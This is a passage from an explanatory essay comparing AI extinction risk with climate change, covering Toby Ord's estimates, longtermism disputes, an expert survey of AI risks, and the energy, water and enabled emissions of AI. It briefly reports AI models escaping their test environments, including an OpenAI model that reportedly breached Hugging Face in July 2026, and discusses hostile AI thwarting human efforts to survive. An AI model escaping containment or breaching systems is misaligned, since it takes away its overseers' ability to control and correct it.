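| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that the philosopher put the risk from all dangers combined at 1 in 6.

The climate figure excludes any disaster, however deadly, from which the survivors would eventually recover, though readers can easily mistake it for an estimate of all climate disasters. As AlterNet notes, Ord acknowledged that recoverable disasters could kill billions of people and are probably far more likely than existential ones.

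AI scores higher on this test partly because a hostile AI that was better than humans at planning could foresee and block their efforts to survive. Rising heat and failing harvests do not react to those efforts, so some people in some places would probably find a way to survive. The argument depends on such an AI existing and having hostile goals, and most of the disagreement about Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is over those two conditions.

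In 2024 Ord said the climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book. Emissions were heading for a point between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C for about 40 years, and it was now 2.5 to 4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the true value lay above the old range.

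He could say only that the picture for AI was "mixed". The race between large companies worried him, but he took some comfort because language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. That comfort has weakened since the escapes of July 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in one of them an OpenAI model breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

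Ord could revise his climate figure in response to published measurements and models, but he had nothing comparable for AI and never claimed that he did. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes his warning not to take the numbers as "completely objective" or precise. He meant them to show "the right order of magnitude". Even that is a strong claim for AI. If his AI estimate was ten times too high and his climate estimate ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

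### Why extinction might count for more than its victims

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years.

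Longtermists have compared dangers by estimating how many future lives are at stake. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, assumed that 100 trillion more people will be born if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save a million lives on average. By this reasoning, a disaster matters mostly for how it affects humanity's chance of survival. Climate change could kill tens of millions of people and still matter less than a very small change in the risk from AI.

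Émile Torres finds this monstrous. In the 2021 Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the probability that 100 trillion unborn people will exist. By their arithmetic, Torres says, they would have to flip a coin. Torres also quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", calling the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argues that such reasoning gives wealthy people a "moral excuse" to neglect the South Asians and Maldivians whom warming will hurt most. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and AI-safety donor, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds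 on itself as it probably once did on Venus.

Another philosopher, Rupert Read, agreed in The Conversation that longtermism does not take climate breakdown seriously, although he wants people to care about the world a thousand years from now. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, adds that the focus on existential dangers leaves the social and economic causes of present misery unexamined.

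Longtermists reply that Torres mistakes a way of classifying disasters for an attitude toward them, and that a lawyer who calls one crime genocide and another murder is not excusing murder. They also accuse Torres of quoting selectively. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom calling a recoverable collapse of civilization "a small misstep for mankind" but leaves out the next sentence, in which he suggests regarding both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

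The same dispute followed *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that accused longtermists of painting a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". A reader replied in the comments by quoting the works Torres had cited. In one, the researcher John Halstead calls climate change "one of the most important problems in the world", but ranks AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war above it as priorities for the next donor or worker "because they are so neglected".

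The longtermists have the stronger case about their attitude, but they have not fully answered Torres's point about consequences. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions one can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 years, at least to begin with, and nearly all the climate deaths that people now alive could witness fall within those years. Philosophers may treat that as an exercise, but donors can act on it. Halstead's argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on trillions of unborn people. But it is about where the next dollar should go, not which danger is worse, and it weakens as funding for AI safety grows.

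The reader who defended the longtermists also found what looks like a serious error by MacAskill. MacAskill had guessed that farming could survive even 15°C of warming, because most regions would stay below the temperatures that kill crops, about 45 to 47°C. But temperatures of only 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy almost the entire maize yield, even if the plants survive. Anyone who relied on MacAskill's guess would have underestimated the existential risk from warming, by longtermists' own standards.

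### What 272 experts were asked

In the October 2026 essay discussed above, Prideaux also objects to the repeated claim that AI experts see a 10 percent probability of human extinction from AI this decade. "But that is not what they said", she writes, and she is right about the study she cites.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts judged severity only for the risks they knew well, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030.

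The top level was "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it caused any one of these:

- more than 1 million deaths
- more than $100 billion in financial losses
- intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as "[g]lobal democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in"

If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

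A catastrophe in this sense can fall far short of extinction. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a wave of AI-enabled fraud that cost as much would qualify even if nobody died. Extinction would also qualify, since the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the survey, describes physical harm at the top level as more than 1 million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". One expert might have put ten points on catastrophe while thinking of a financial crash, and another while thinking of human extinction. Their answers would look the same, so the survey gives no estimate of extinction risk.

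Forecasts with a higher threshold help show how much the definition matters. Saeri and colleagues point to forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that uses nearly the same threshold. The definition doesn't account for all of the gap, because the estimates came from different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, that some had volunteered, and that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practiced forecasters do.

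The 18 figures also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. The total would be at least 180 percent. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, repeats the researchers' warning against combining them into one number.

The people who announced the survey do not seem to have caused the error. The University of Queensland's press release (2026) and Axios's report both gave the thresholds for deaths and money. The meme Prideaux saw on a neighbor's phone may not have come from the survey. Its figure of 10 percent within a decade is close to the one Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September. If he was the source, the meme reported one researcher's opinion fairly accurately. Some surveys have also asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one from 2022, 48 percent of 738 attendees at AI conferences gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, according to *AI Experts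 on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two AI catastrophe advocates.

### Putting numbers on both dangers

Prideaux says climate change already causes harm on the scale the survey calls catastrophic. Her figure of 96,893 deaths in a single year comes from *Global excess deaths associated with heatwaves in 2023* (2025), which estimated that heatwaves killed 178,486 people that year and attributed 54.29 percent of those deaths to human-caused warming.

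One way to compare an uncertain disaster with a steady toll is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. A 10 percent chance of a million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths. The survey covered five years, while Prideaux's figure covers only 2023. Five years of heatwave deaths at the 2023 rate come to about 484,000. By this measure, climate change is almost five times worse than an AI risk of the size that made headlines.

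The table shows that the result reverses easily. The last two rows use Ord's probabilities and, for simplicity, assume that every existential catastrophe kills everyone.

| What is counted | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from climate change | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, with a 10% chance that AI kills 1 million | 100,000 | 484,000 | Climate change |
| Five years, with a 0.01–0.35% chance that AI kills 800 million | 80,000 to 2.8 million | 484,000 | Either |
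| A century, counting the 8.3 billion people now alive | 830 million | 8.3 million, plus deaths in disasters that humanity survives | AI, unless those disasters kill over 8 million people a year |
| A century, counting 100 trillion future people | 10 trillion | 100 billion, plus the same disasters | AI, by about 100 to 1 |

The climate column is too low because it leaves out floods, hunger and disease, and assumes that heat deaths stay at their 2023 level for five years. *People are dying from climate change. But how many?* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the World Health Organization put the annual toll from a wider set of causes at 150,000 in 2003 and about 166,000 a year later. Both figures were almost certainly too low, and researchers are now preparing a new count. The AI column may also be too low, since "more than 1 million" has no upper limit. It could also be too high, because many of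 the catastrophes the experts had in mind might kill few people.

The third row shows that a person can rank AI first without being a longtermist. Suppose climate disasters killed a million people a year for a century, or 100 million in all. A 1.2 percent chance that AI kills everyone now alive would have the same expected death toll. Someone who accepts Ord's 10 percent will therefore put AI first even without counting unborn people, while someone who thinks the figure is 0.1 percent will put climate change first.

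In the fourth row, the known climate deaths no longer affect the ranking, because ten million deaths are too few to change the rounded totals. The ranking depends entirely on the ratio between Ord's two estimates of existential risk, which are the least certain numbers in the comparison. Counting future people greatly raises the stakes but adds no evidence about which danger is more likely to end humanity.

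### Do the two warnings face the same test?

Prideaux objects more to the different standards of proof. For decades, she writes, climate scientists had to clear "ever higher bars of definitive proof" before anyone took their concerns seriously. Now people accept a threshold that "sounds apocalyptic when attached to AI" based on expert opinion, while they treat equal or greater harm from warming as evidence in an unfinished debate.

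The evidence for climate harm is better than the evidence for AI catastrophe. The researchers used records from 2,013 places in 67 countries and territories to estimate how deaths rise during heatwaves. They applied that relationship to the whole world in 2023, then compared the result with a simulated climate without human influence. The 96,893 deaths are therefore calculated rather than counted from death certificates, but other scientists can check each step against records. The uncertainty is also modest. The range for the share due to warming implies a toll between about 82,000 and 110,000, while the highest tournament forecast for AI is 35 times the lowest. Scientists can also check climate projections against decades of measured temperatures.

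Climate figures can be misread as well. The headline of the Potsdam Institute's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* (2025) attributes the surge to climate change. The 546,000 annual deaths include people whom heat would have killed even in a stable climate, but a hasty reader would conclude that warming caused them all.

It is less clear that AI warnings have had an easier time than climate warnings. They spread quickly online in September 2026, but the president called them a hoax, and Congress had passed no law against the danger. Governments, by contrast, signed a climate treaty in 1992 and have met almost every year since to negotiate over it. Prideaux's complaint is fair about headlines and conversation but much weaker about law. More proof might not have helped the climate cause much. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), the work of 146 experts on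 climate and health, calls for governments to recognize a global health emergency. Helen Clark, who chairs its board, says that what's missing "is not evidence, but the political will".

Human extinction from AI also can't be documented the way heat deaths are, because no one would be left to record it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Climate campaigners have relied on that principle ever since. It covers AI too, if the threat is credible, and a campaigner who invokes it for ice sheets can't consistently demand that AI researchers show recorded deaths.

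The principle sets no minimum for how credible a threat must be, so it would justify action against any imaginable disaster. A reasonable test would require a plausible chain of causes with some observable early links. A model's escape from its test environment is one such link, but more would have to happen before extinction, and the escape doesn't establish that the probability of extinction is 10 percent or any other figure.

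Expected deaths put observed and speculative harm on one scale, but a total is only as trustworthy as its weakest input. That input is decent for climate deaths over the next five years, but for AI it is a probability on which informed people differ a hundredfold or more. The comparison still shows what someone would have to believe to rank one danger above the other. A government can't use it alone to decide how to divide its money, because that also depends on how much harm each policy would prevent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which remedies would work.

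### What each side concedes

Some advocates on each side take the other side's danger seriously. Hinton said that he would not like to "devalue climate change", and Ord accepts that warming could kill enormous numbers of people. On the climate side, Prideaux writes that the AI danger "rolls my gut".

Other climate and environmental writers go further than she does. In the podcast episode *Is AI digital coal?*, the climate futurist Steffen (2026) treats the "AI crisis" as real and asks whether experience with climate can help people live through it. Beeson has written gloomily about the environment for years, but in *From climate crisis to AI catastrophe* he warns that unchecked superintelligence could eclipse every other threat. The climate journalist Amy Westervelt declines to rank the two. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"* (2026), she calls nuclear war, climate change and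 an AI takeover "eminently avoidable if we simply make different choices". She is angrier at moderates who call these disasters inevitable than at pundits who call the warnings alarmist.

The 272 experts also treated the two dangers as connected, since one of the 24 risks they rated was environmental harm from AI itself. They gave it a 12 percent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, assuming sensible precautions, the same as for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

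## AI's energy use, and the reply that critics exaggerate it

Climate advocates object to AI because its computers run on electricity, much of which still comes from burning coal and gas. Defenders of AI reply that a question to a chatbot takes about as much electricity as a microwave oven uses in one second. That figure is right, but it covers only individual use, and most climate advocates are worried about data centers or the industry as a whole. AI's electricity use can be trivial for one user, enormous for the town beside a data center, and modest as a share of the world's total.

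### The whole industry

The most widely used totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent in a year. It projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or 3 percent of world electricity demand. One terawatt-hour would supply more than 90,000 American homes for a year.

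These totals cover every kind of data center, including those that handle email, banking and streaming. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie separates the sites that focus on AI. They used 155 TWh in 2025, about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew by half that year, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. That would add about 310 TWh, or two-thirds of the growth the agency projects for all data centers.

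As Ritchie explains, the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and the power they draw, rather than adding up prompts, which makes the 2025 figure fairly solid. The 2030 figure is a projection, but the agency's high and low scenarios for that year are within about 100 TWh of the central one, and they diverge only later. Data centers take years to build, so companies have already committed to much of what will be running by 2030.

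In November the agency's annual outlook raised the 2030 figure slightly, to about 1,000 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the agency's forecast for carbon dioxide. Emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use, which implies that the average unit of electricity would produce less carbon dioxide.

In April the IEA expected those emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, so they are now about 175 million tonnes, roughly 0.5 percent of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use. Climate advocates can answer that total emissions have to fall fast, and that a new source that doubles makes this harder. Ritchie reports that data centers may account for 9 percent of the growth in the world's electricity demand over five years, but as much as half of the growth in the United States.

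Forecasts of computers' electricity use have been both too high and too low. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins on the US coal industry, which claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Utilities believed such claims and built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. A 2023 commentary in Fortune cited a projection that Nvidia's new AI servers would use more than 85.4 TWh a year by 2027, but AI data centers were using almost twice that by 2025. The same commentary said AI's carbon footprint was approaching 1 percent of global emissions, which is at least twice what all data centers emit now.

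### One data center

World averages don't show how concentrated data centers are. They use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie. The newest sites are also very large. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of about 540 megawatts each. At full power, a site of that size would use 4.7 TWh a year, about 3 percent of what all AI data centers used in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation, notes that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

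Campaigners sometimes make AI data centers sound bigger than they are. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, McKibben quotes a consultant who says the largest complexes will draw as much as 2 gigawatts, "roughly 15 times" what Philadelphia needs at its summer peak. That would mean the city needs only about 80 watts for each of its 1.6 million residents, including the power for homes, offices, trains and air conditioning. By Ritchie's figures, the average American accounts for around 1,400 watts. Two gigawatts is still a remarkable amount for one complex, but it is close to Philadelphia's own demand, not 15 times as much.

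Utilities often need years to connect a data center to the grid, so some American developers plan to build their own gas plants on site. Kauf shows 47 gigawatts of these onsite projects under development or proposed. The IEA tracks the projects by satellite and found that builders had cleared land or started construction at about a fifth of them. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

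Climate advocates usually cite larger numbers, which include plants that may never be built. McKibben reports an estimate by Urgewald, a German environmental group, that 37 percent of the gas-plant capacity proposed over two years is linked to data centers and AI. Campaign against Climate Change, a British group, warns in its guide *AI and datacentres* (2026) that US gas projects in development would emit 12.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, double what the country emits in a year. That compares decades of emissions with a single year's; spread over 40 years, the total is about 300 million tonnes a year, or 5 percent of current US emissions. This is still more than all the world's data centers emit today, but companies would have to finish every project to reach it, and not all of the plants are for data centers. McKibben himself cites an estimate that developers request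 grid connections for five to ten times as many data centers as they will build, because they may apply in several places for one project.

The most notorious gas-powered site is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, for its chatbot Grok. xAI brought in portable gas turbines rather than wait for a grid connection. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. xAI had no air permit for them and maintained that temporary turbines did not need one. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15. McKibben reports that xAI later used portable turbines at another site, in Mississippi.

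Small turbines of this type burn more fuel per unit of electricity than modern gas plants. They also release nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Memphis site is in a poor part of the city, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected early. AI's small share of global emissions does not reduce the harm to neighbors who breathe the exhaust.

Technology companies point to the clean power they buy, and Kauf confirms that no other industry signs more corporate contracts for renewable electricity, but their emissions have still risen. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites company disclosures reporting that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019 and that Microsoft's had grown 29 percent since 2020. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes a study that found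 power generation became more carbon-intensive in areas with more AI. The column attributes this to data centers' need for steady power around the clock, which fossil-fuel plants can guarantee.

### One prompt

The best-known critic of these complaints is Andy Masley, who led an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., when WIRED (2025) profiled his campaign against misleading figures. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode (Bateman and Masley, 2026), compares a ChatGPT prompt with microwaving a burrito. On land use, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Masley's calculation that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024. That is 77 times the land that data centers will occupy in 2028, and the sales did not harm the food supply.

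Masley's affiliation with effective altruism invites suspicion, since many effective altruists rank AI above climate change and so have a motive to play down AI's emissions. But people who fear AI also have a motive to exaggerate its emissions, because anger about electricity use has stopped more data centers than fear of extinction has. Masley's arguments are mostly calculations that readers can check for themselves.

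The usual estimate for a text prompt is about 0.3 watt-hours. Ritchie traces it to several sources:

- Google published a median of 0.24 watt-hours for its Gemini chatbot.
- Sam Altman gave about 0.34 for the average ChatGPT query, in a blog post that did not explain the method.
- Epoch AI, a research group, made its own estimate and arrived at around 0.3.
- The AI Energy Score benchmark measured 0.05 watt-hours for a medium text query and 0.3 for a large one. It counts only the main chips, so the totals could be twice as high.

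Two of the four come from companies with something to sell, but the others roughly agree with them.

A billion prompts a day at 0.3 watt-hours each use about 0.11 TWh a year. AI data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, about 1,400 times as much. Ritchie also tries much higher figures, 10 billion prompts a day at 1 watt-hour each, and still gets only 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 percent of the data centers' total.

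So both sides can be right. Someone who gives up chatbots to help the climate saves almost no electricity, because 100 prompts use as much as the average American does in just over a minute. Yet the industry uses a great deal, mostly for other things. Ritchie calls the other 98 percent a puzzle, because companies do not publish what their machines are doing. Training and video explain some of it. She thinks the largest part may be AI that runs inside other products, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and office software. People often use these without choosing to, so a boycott of chatbots would leave them running. For the same reason, the small amount of electricity a prompt uses does not justify a gas plant.

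### Agents and training

Text prompts are also a poor guide to future demand. An agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, each of which may need a long response from the model. Ritchie reports that the chips alone use from several to tens of watt-hours per task. She imagines a heavy user who gives an agent 24 demanding tasks a day, each using 100 watt-hours including cooling and other equipment. That person would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as one cycle of a tumble dryer and about 7 percent of the average American's electricity.

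The table adds agents and training to the earlier calculation. The agent rows are hypothetical and use Ritchie's high figure, so their values would be a tenth as large if a typical task took 10 watt-hours.

| What is counted | Electricity (TWh) | Compared with all AI data centers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion text prompts a day for a year, at 0.3 Wh | 0.11 | 0.07% |
| 10 billion long text prompts a day for a year, at 1 Wh | 3.65 | 2% |
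| 1 billion agent tasks a day for a year, at 100 Wh | 36.5 | 24% |
| 100 million heavy agent users for a year, at 2.4 kWh a day | 88 | 57% |
| Training xAI's Grok 4 once, as reported | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| A 1-gigawatt site training at full power for 90 days | 2.2 | 1.4% |

Training Grok 4 took as much electricity as answering a billion text prompts a day for almost three years, but a single training run is a small part of the industry's total electricity use. Agents could become a large part of it if they are adopted as widely as chatbots have been.

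Published figures for a typical prompt might not reflect that change at all. Suppose one request in a hundred is an agent task that takes 100 watt-hours and the rest take 0.3. The median stays at 0.3, while the average rises to 1.3. A company could truthfully report that its median prompt used no more electricity than before, even though its average use per request had quadrupled.

Defenders of AI also point to real gains in efficiency. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But AI data centers' total energy use grew by half in 2025, because people used AI more and for more energy-intensive tasks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, calls typical chatbot use negligible "so far", then asks readers to imagine a billion people with ten agents each. If each agent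 made one request a minute, at the report's figure of 0.2 watt-hours per request, they would use about 1,050 TWh a year, more than twice what all data centers used in 2025.

### The water figures in *Empire of AI*

One dispute about exaggeration concerned water. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the AI industry is building empires, which, in the words of the climate outlet Drilled, "are built on resource extraction". One of her examples is a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. She writes that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents.

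Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed that Hao's numbers in *Empire of AI* left each resident about 0.2 liters of water a day, far less than a person needs to drink. He suspected that someone had mistaken cubic meters for liters. Hao first replied that most of his criticisms reflected "philosophical differences", but she sent him the document behind the figure, which she had obtained through a freedom of information request. The Chilean water agency had labeled cubic meters as liters, making the figure 1,000 times too small.

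In December, Hao (2025) published a correction. The data center could use 5.33 billion liters a year, and the residents had used 5.10 billion, so the ratio was 1.045, not 1,045. She took full responsibility for failing to check whether the original number made sense.

Masley's other main criticism was that Hao had confused two measures of water use. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027. The study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, gave that figure for withdrawal and put consumption at about a tenth of it. Power plants take most of the water and return most of what they take. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley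 praised her for both corrections.

Hao and Masley still disagree about the Chilean site. Google's figure of 169 liters a second was the most it would be allowed to draw, and Masley thinks actual use would be far lower. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used about 20 percent of it. He estimates that the Chilean site would have added 3 percent to demand on a water system that serves 650,000 people, though correcting a small error in his calculation gives about 2.6 percent. Hao kept the maximum because researchers have not agreed on how far to reduce it to estimate actual use, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for instance, sought permission to use 48 percent more water at three data centers in Aragon, Spain.

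Hao's phrase "could use" is accurate for a maximum, but she compares that maximum with what residents actually used, and many readers will mistake it for use in an ordinary year. Masley's discount relies on one other place, The Dalles, a town of about 16,000. The Oregonian reported in 2022 that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the town's water. The same volume would be about 2 percent of demand on the Chilean system, which shows how much the setting matters. Masley has titled another essay "The AI water issue is fake", which goes well beyond what he showed about Hao's book.

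Water figures can also be too low. Campaign against Climate Change says the estimate for a planned data center in Northumberland, England, counted the water used for cooling but not the water needed to generate the center's electricity. The group says the true figure is around 50 times higher.

### Emissions that AI enables

Some climate advocates think people arguing over data centers overlook AI's main effect on the climate, which is its enabled emissions. These are the greenhouse gases released because AI helped others to produce more. Oil companies, for example, use AI to find deposits, place wells and extract more from existing fields. The IET, a British engineering institution, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30 percent and expand recoverable oil reserves by 8 to 20 percent.

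Will and Holly Alpine, who worked at Microsoft before they founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, published an estimate of the global effect in the journal npj Climate Action in August 2026. Their co-authors were Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University and Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, the team gathered data and forecasts on how much AI improves productivity in fossil fuels and renewable energy. They fed those gains into a model of the world economy that calculates how cheaper production changes prices and output, and they adjusted the model to match the IEA's projections for 2035.

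Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports on 64 scenarios, with AI adoption ranging from none to heavy use. Emissions fell only in the scenarios where AI brought no gain to fossil fuels. AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas to cancel the effect on emissions.

News reports did not clearly distinguish two of the study's results, but Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* does. After subtracting the emissions that AI avoids by helping renewables, the study finds a net increase of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2 to 4.8 percent of energy-related emissions in 2024. The widely quoted claim that the emissions AI enables are 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centers does not subtract the avoided emissions. The net figure is closer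 to 3 to 10 times. Both ratios use data centers' current emissions, which will rise by 2035. For 2035, Greenpeace USA (2026) quotes a maximum of eight times, and it calls AI's help to the fossil fuel industry "an even bigger climate threat than data centers".

If the model is right, even the low end of the range supports Greenpeace's comparison. The model's weak point is its forecasts of how much AI will raise drilling productivity. Many such forecasts come from oil companies, banks and consultants, some of whom profit from enthusiasm about AI. If they exaggerate, an estimate that relies on them will be too high. The model also leaves out possible clean-technology breakthroughs such as fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the team, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone could model that. "There is a lot of AI dreaming out there", he said. A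 study in the same journal a year earlier, which the LSE announced, estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, but only if people apply it effectively in power, transport and food.

Brian Janous, a former colleague of Holly Alpine at Microsoft who now develops data centers, expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather focus on using AI to help it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, denies that producing more energy conflicts with lower emissions and says its members are doing both. That reply concerns emissions from the industry's own operations, but most of the carbon dioxide from oil and gas comes from customers burning them, and the study is about how much more they would burn. Microsoft said that progress on decarbonization must balance "today's energy needs" with innovation for tomorrow, which does not dispute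 the estimate.

Enabled emissions have little to do with chatbots. Software that interprets seismic surveys or guides a drill is usually built for that purpose, and technology companies sell it under contract. Quitting ChatGPT does not affect those contracts, and a pause on larger general-purpose models might not either. Climate advocates who take the study seriously have reason to spend less effort on personal AI use and more on what Microsoft and its rivals sell to oil companies.

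The IEA estimates that if AI also makes the economy grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. By comparison, data centers now use less than half a percent of the world's final energy.

### Companies that warn of catastrophe and buy gigawatts

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, are among the largest users of AI computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come into use in 2026. One gigawatt of capacity running at full power uses 8.8 TWh a year, 80 times as much as a billion text prompts a day. Climate advocates find it hard to accept warnings about humanity's future from companies that are adding to another danger, climate change.

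Climate activist Bill McKibben reports that OpenAI hired John McCarrick, an advocate of natural gas who had worked on energy in the first Trump administration, to lead its global energy policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that in the short term, powering AI "probably looks like more natural gas".

Since 2023, Anthropic has answered the broader charge by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that it is better for cautious developers to lead than careless ones. The most capable models require enormous computing power. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument and puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could consider the extra carbon dioxide justified.

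The argument is coherent, but almost any harm looks acceptable when the alternative is extinction. The argument also depends on the company's presence making AI safer overall. If Jacob Coxon's accusations against Anthropic are right, the emissions bring no safety benefit.

Even if Anthropic is right, its argument justifies buying computing power but not running it on gas. McKibben wants developers who must build to supply their own new clean energy, and he quotes the head of NextEra, an energy company, as saying that solar and battery projects can reach the grid in 12 to 18 months. A company in a race may refuse to wait that long, or may be unable to get permits under an administration that cancels solar projects, but the danger of extinction doesn't strengthen either reason for using gas.

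The charge of inconsistency mostly doesn't apply to AI catastrophe advocates outside the AI companies. Bernie Sanders's proposed pause on advanced AI would reduce demand for new data centers, whatever his reasons for it. McKibben, who signed the extinction statement, supports a moratorium on new data centers.

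## The charge that AI doom repeats climate alarmism

When President Trump set fear of AI beside "the Global Warming Scam" in September 2026, accelerationists and climate skeptics had already been linking the two for years. The comparison usually mixes three arguments, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Earlier prophets of doom were wrong, so the people who warn about AI are probably wrong too.
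- Whatever the danger, the proposed remedy is more power for the state.
- The same people and institutions move from one scare to the next.

All three arguments appear in The Dossier's 2026 article *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*. It says that the dates in climate predictions passed "but the demands did not recede", and that the remedy is "always centralized control over society". Its main example of a serial alarmist is Bill McKibben, because he signed the 2023 extinction statement. Better-known critics tend to rely on one of the arguments, and some accept that climate change is dangerous.

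### Thiel and Andreessen

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, and the Washington Post obtained recordings. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", or "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI catastrophe advocate who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Thiel called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

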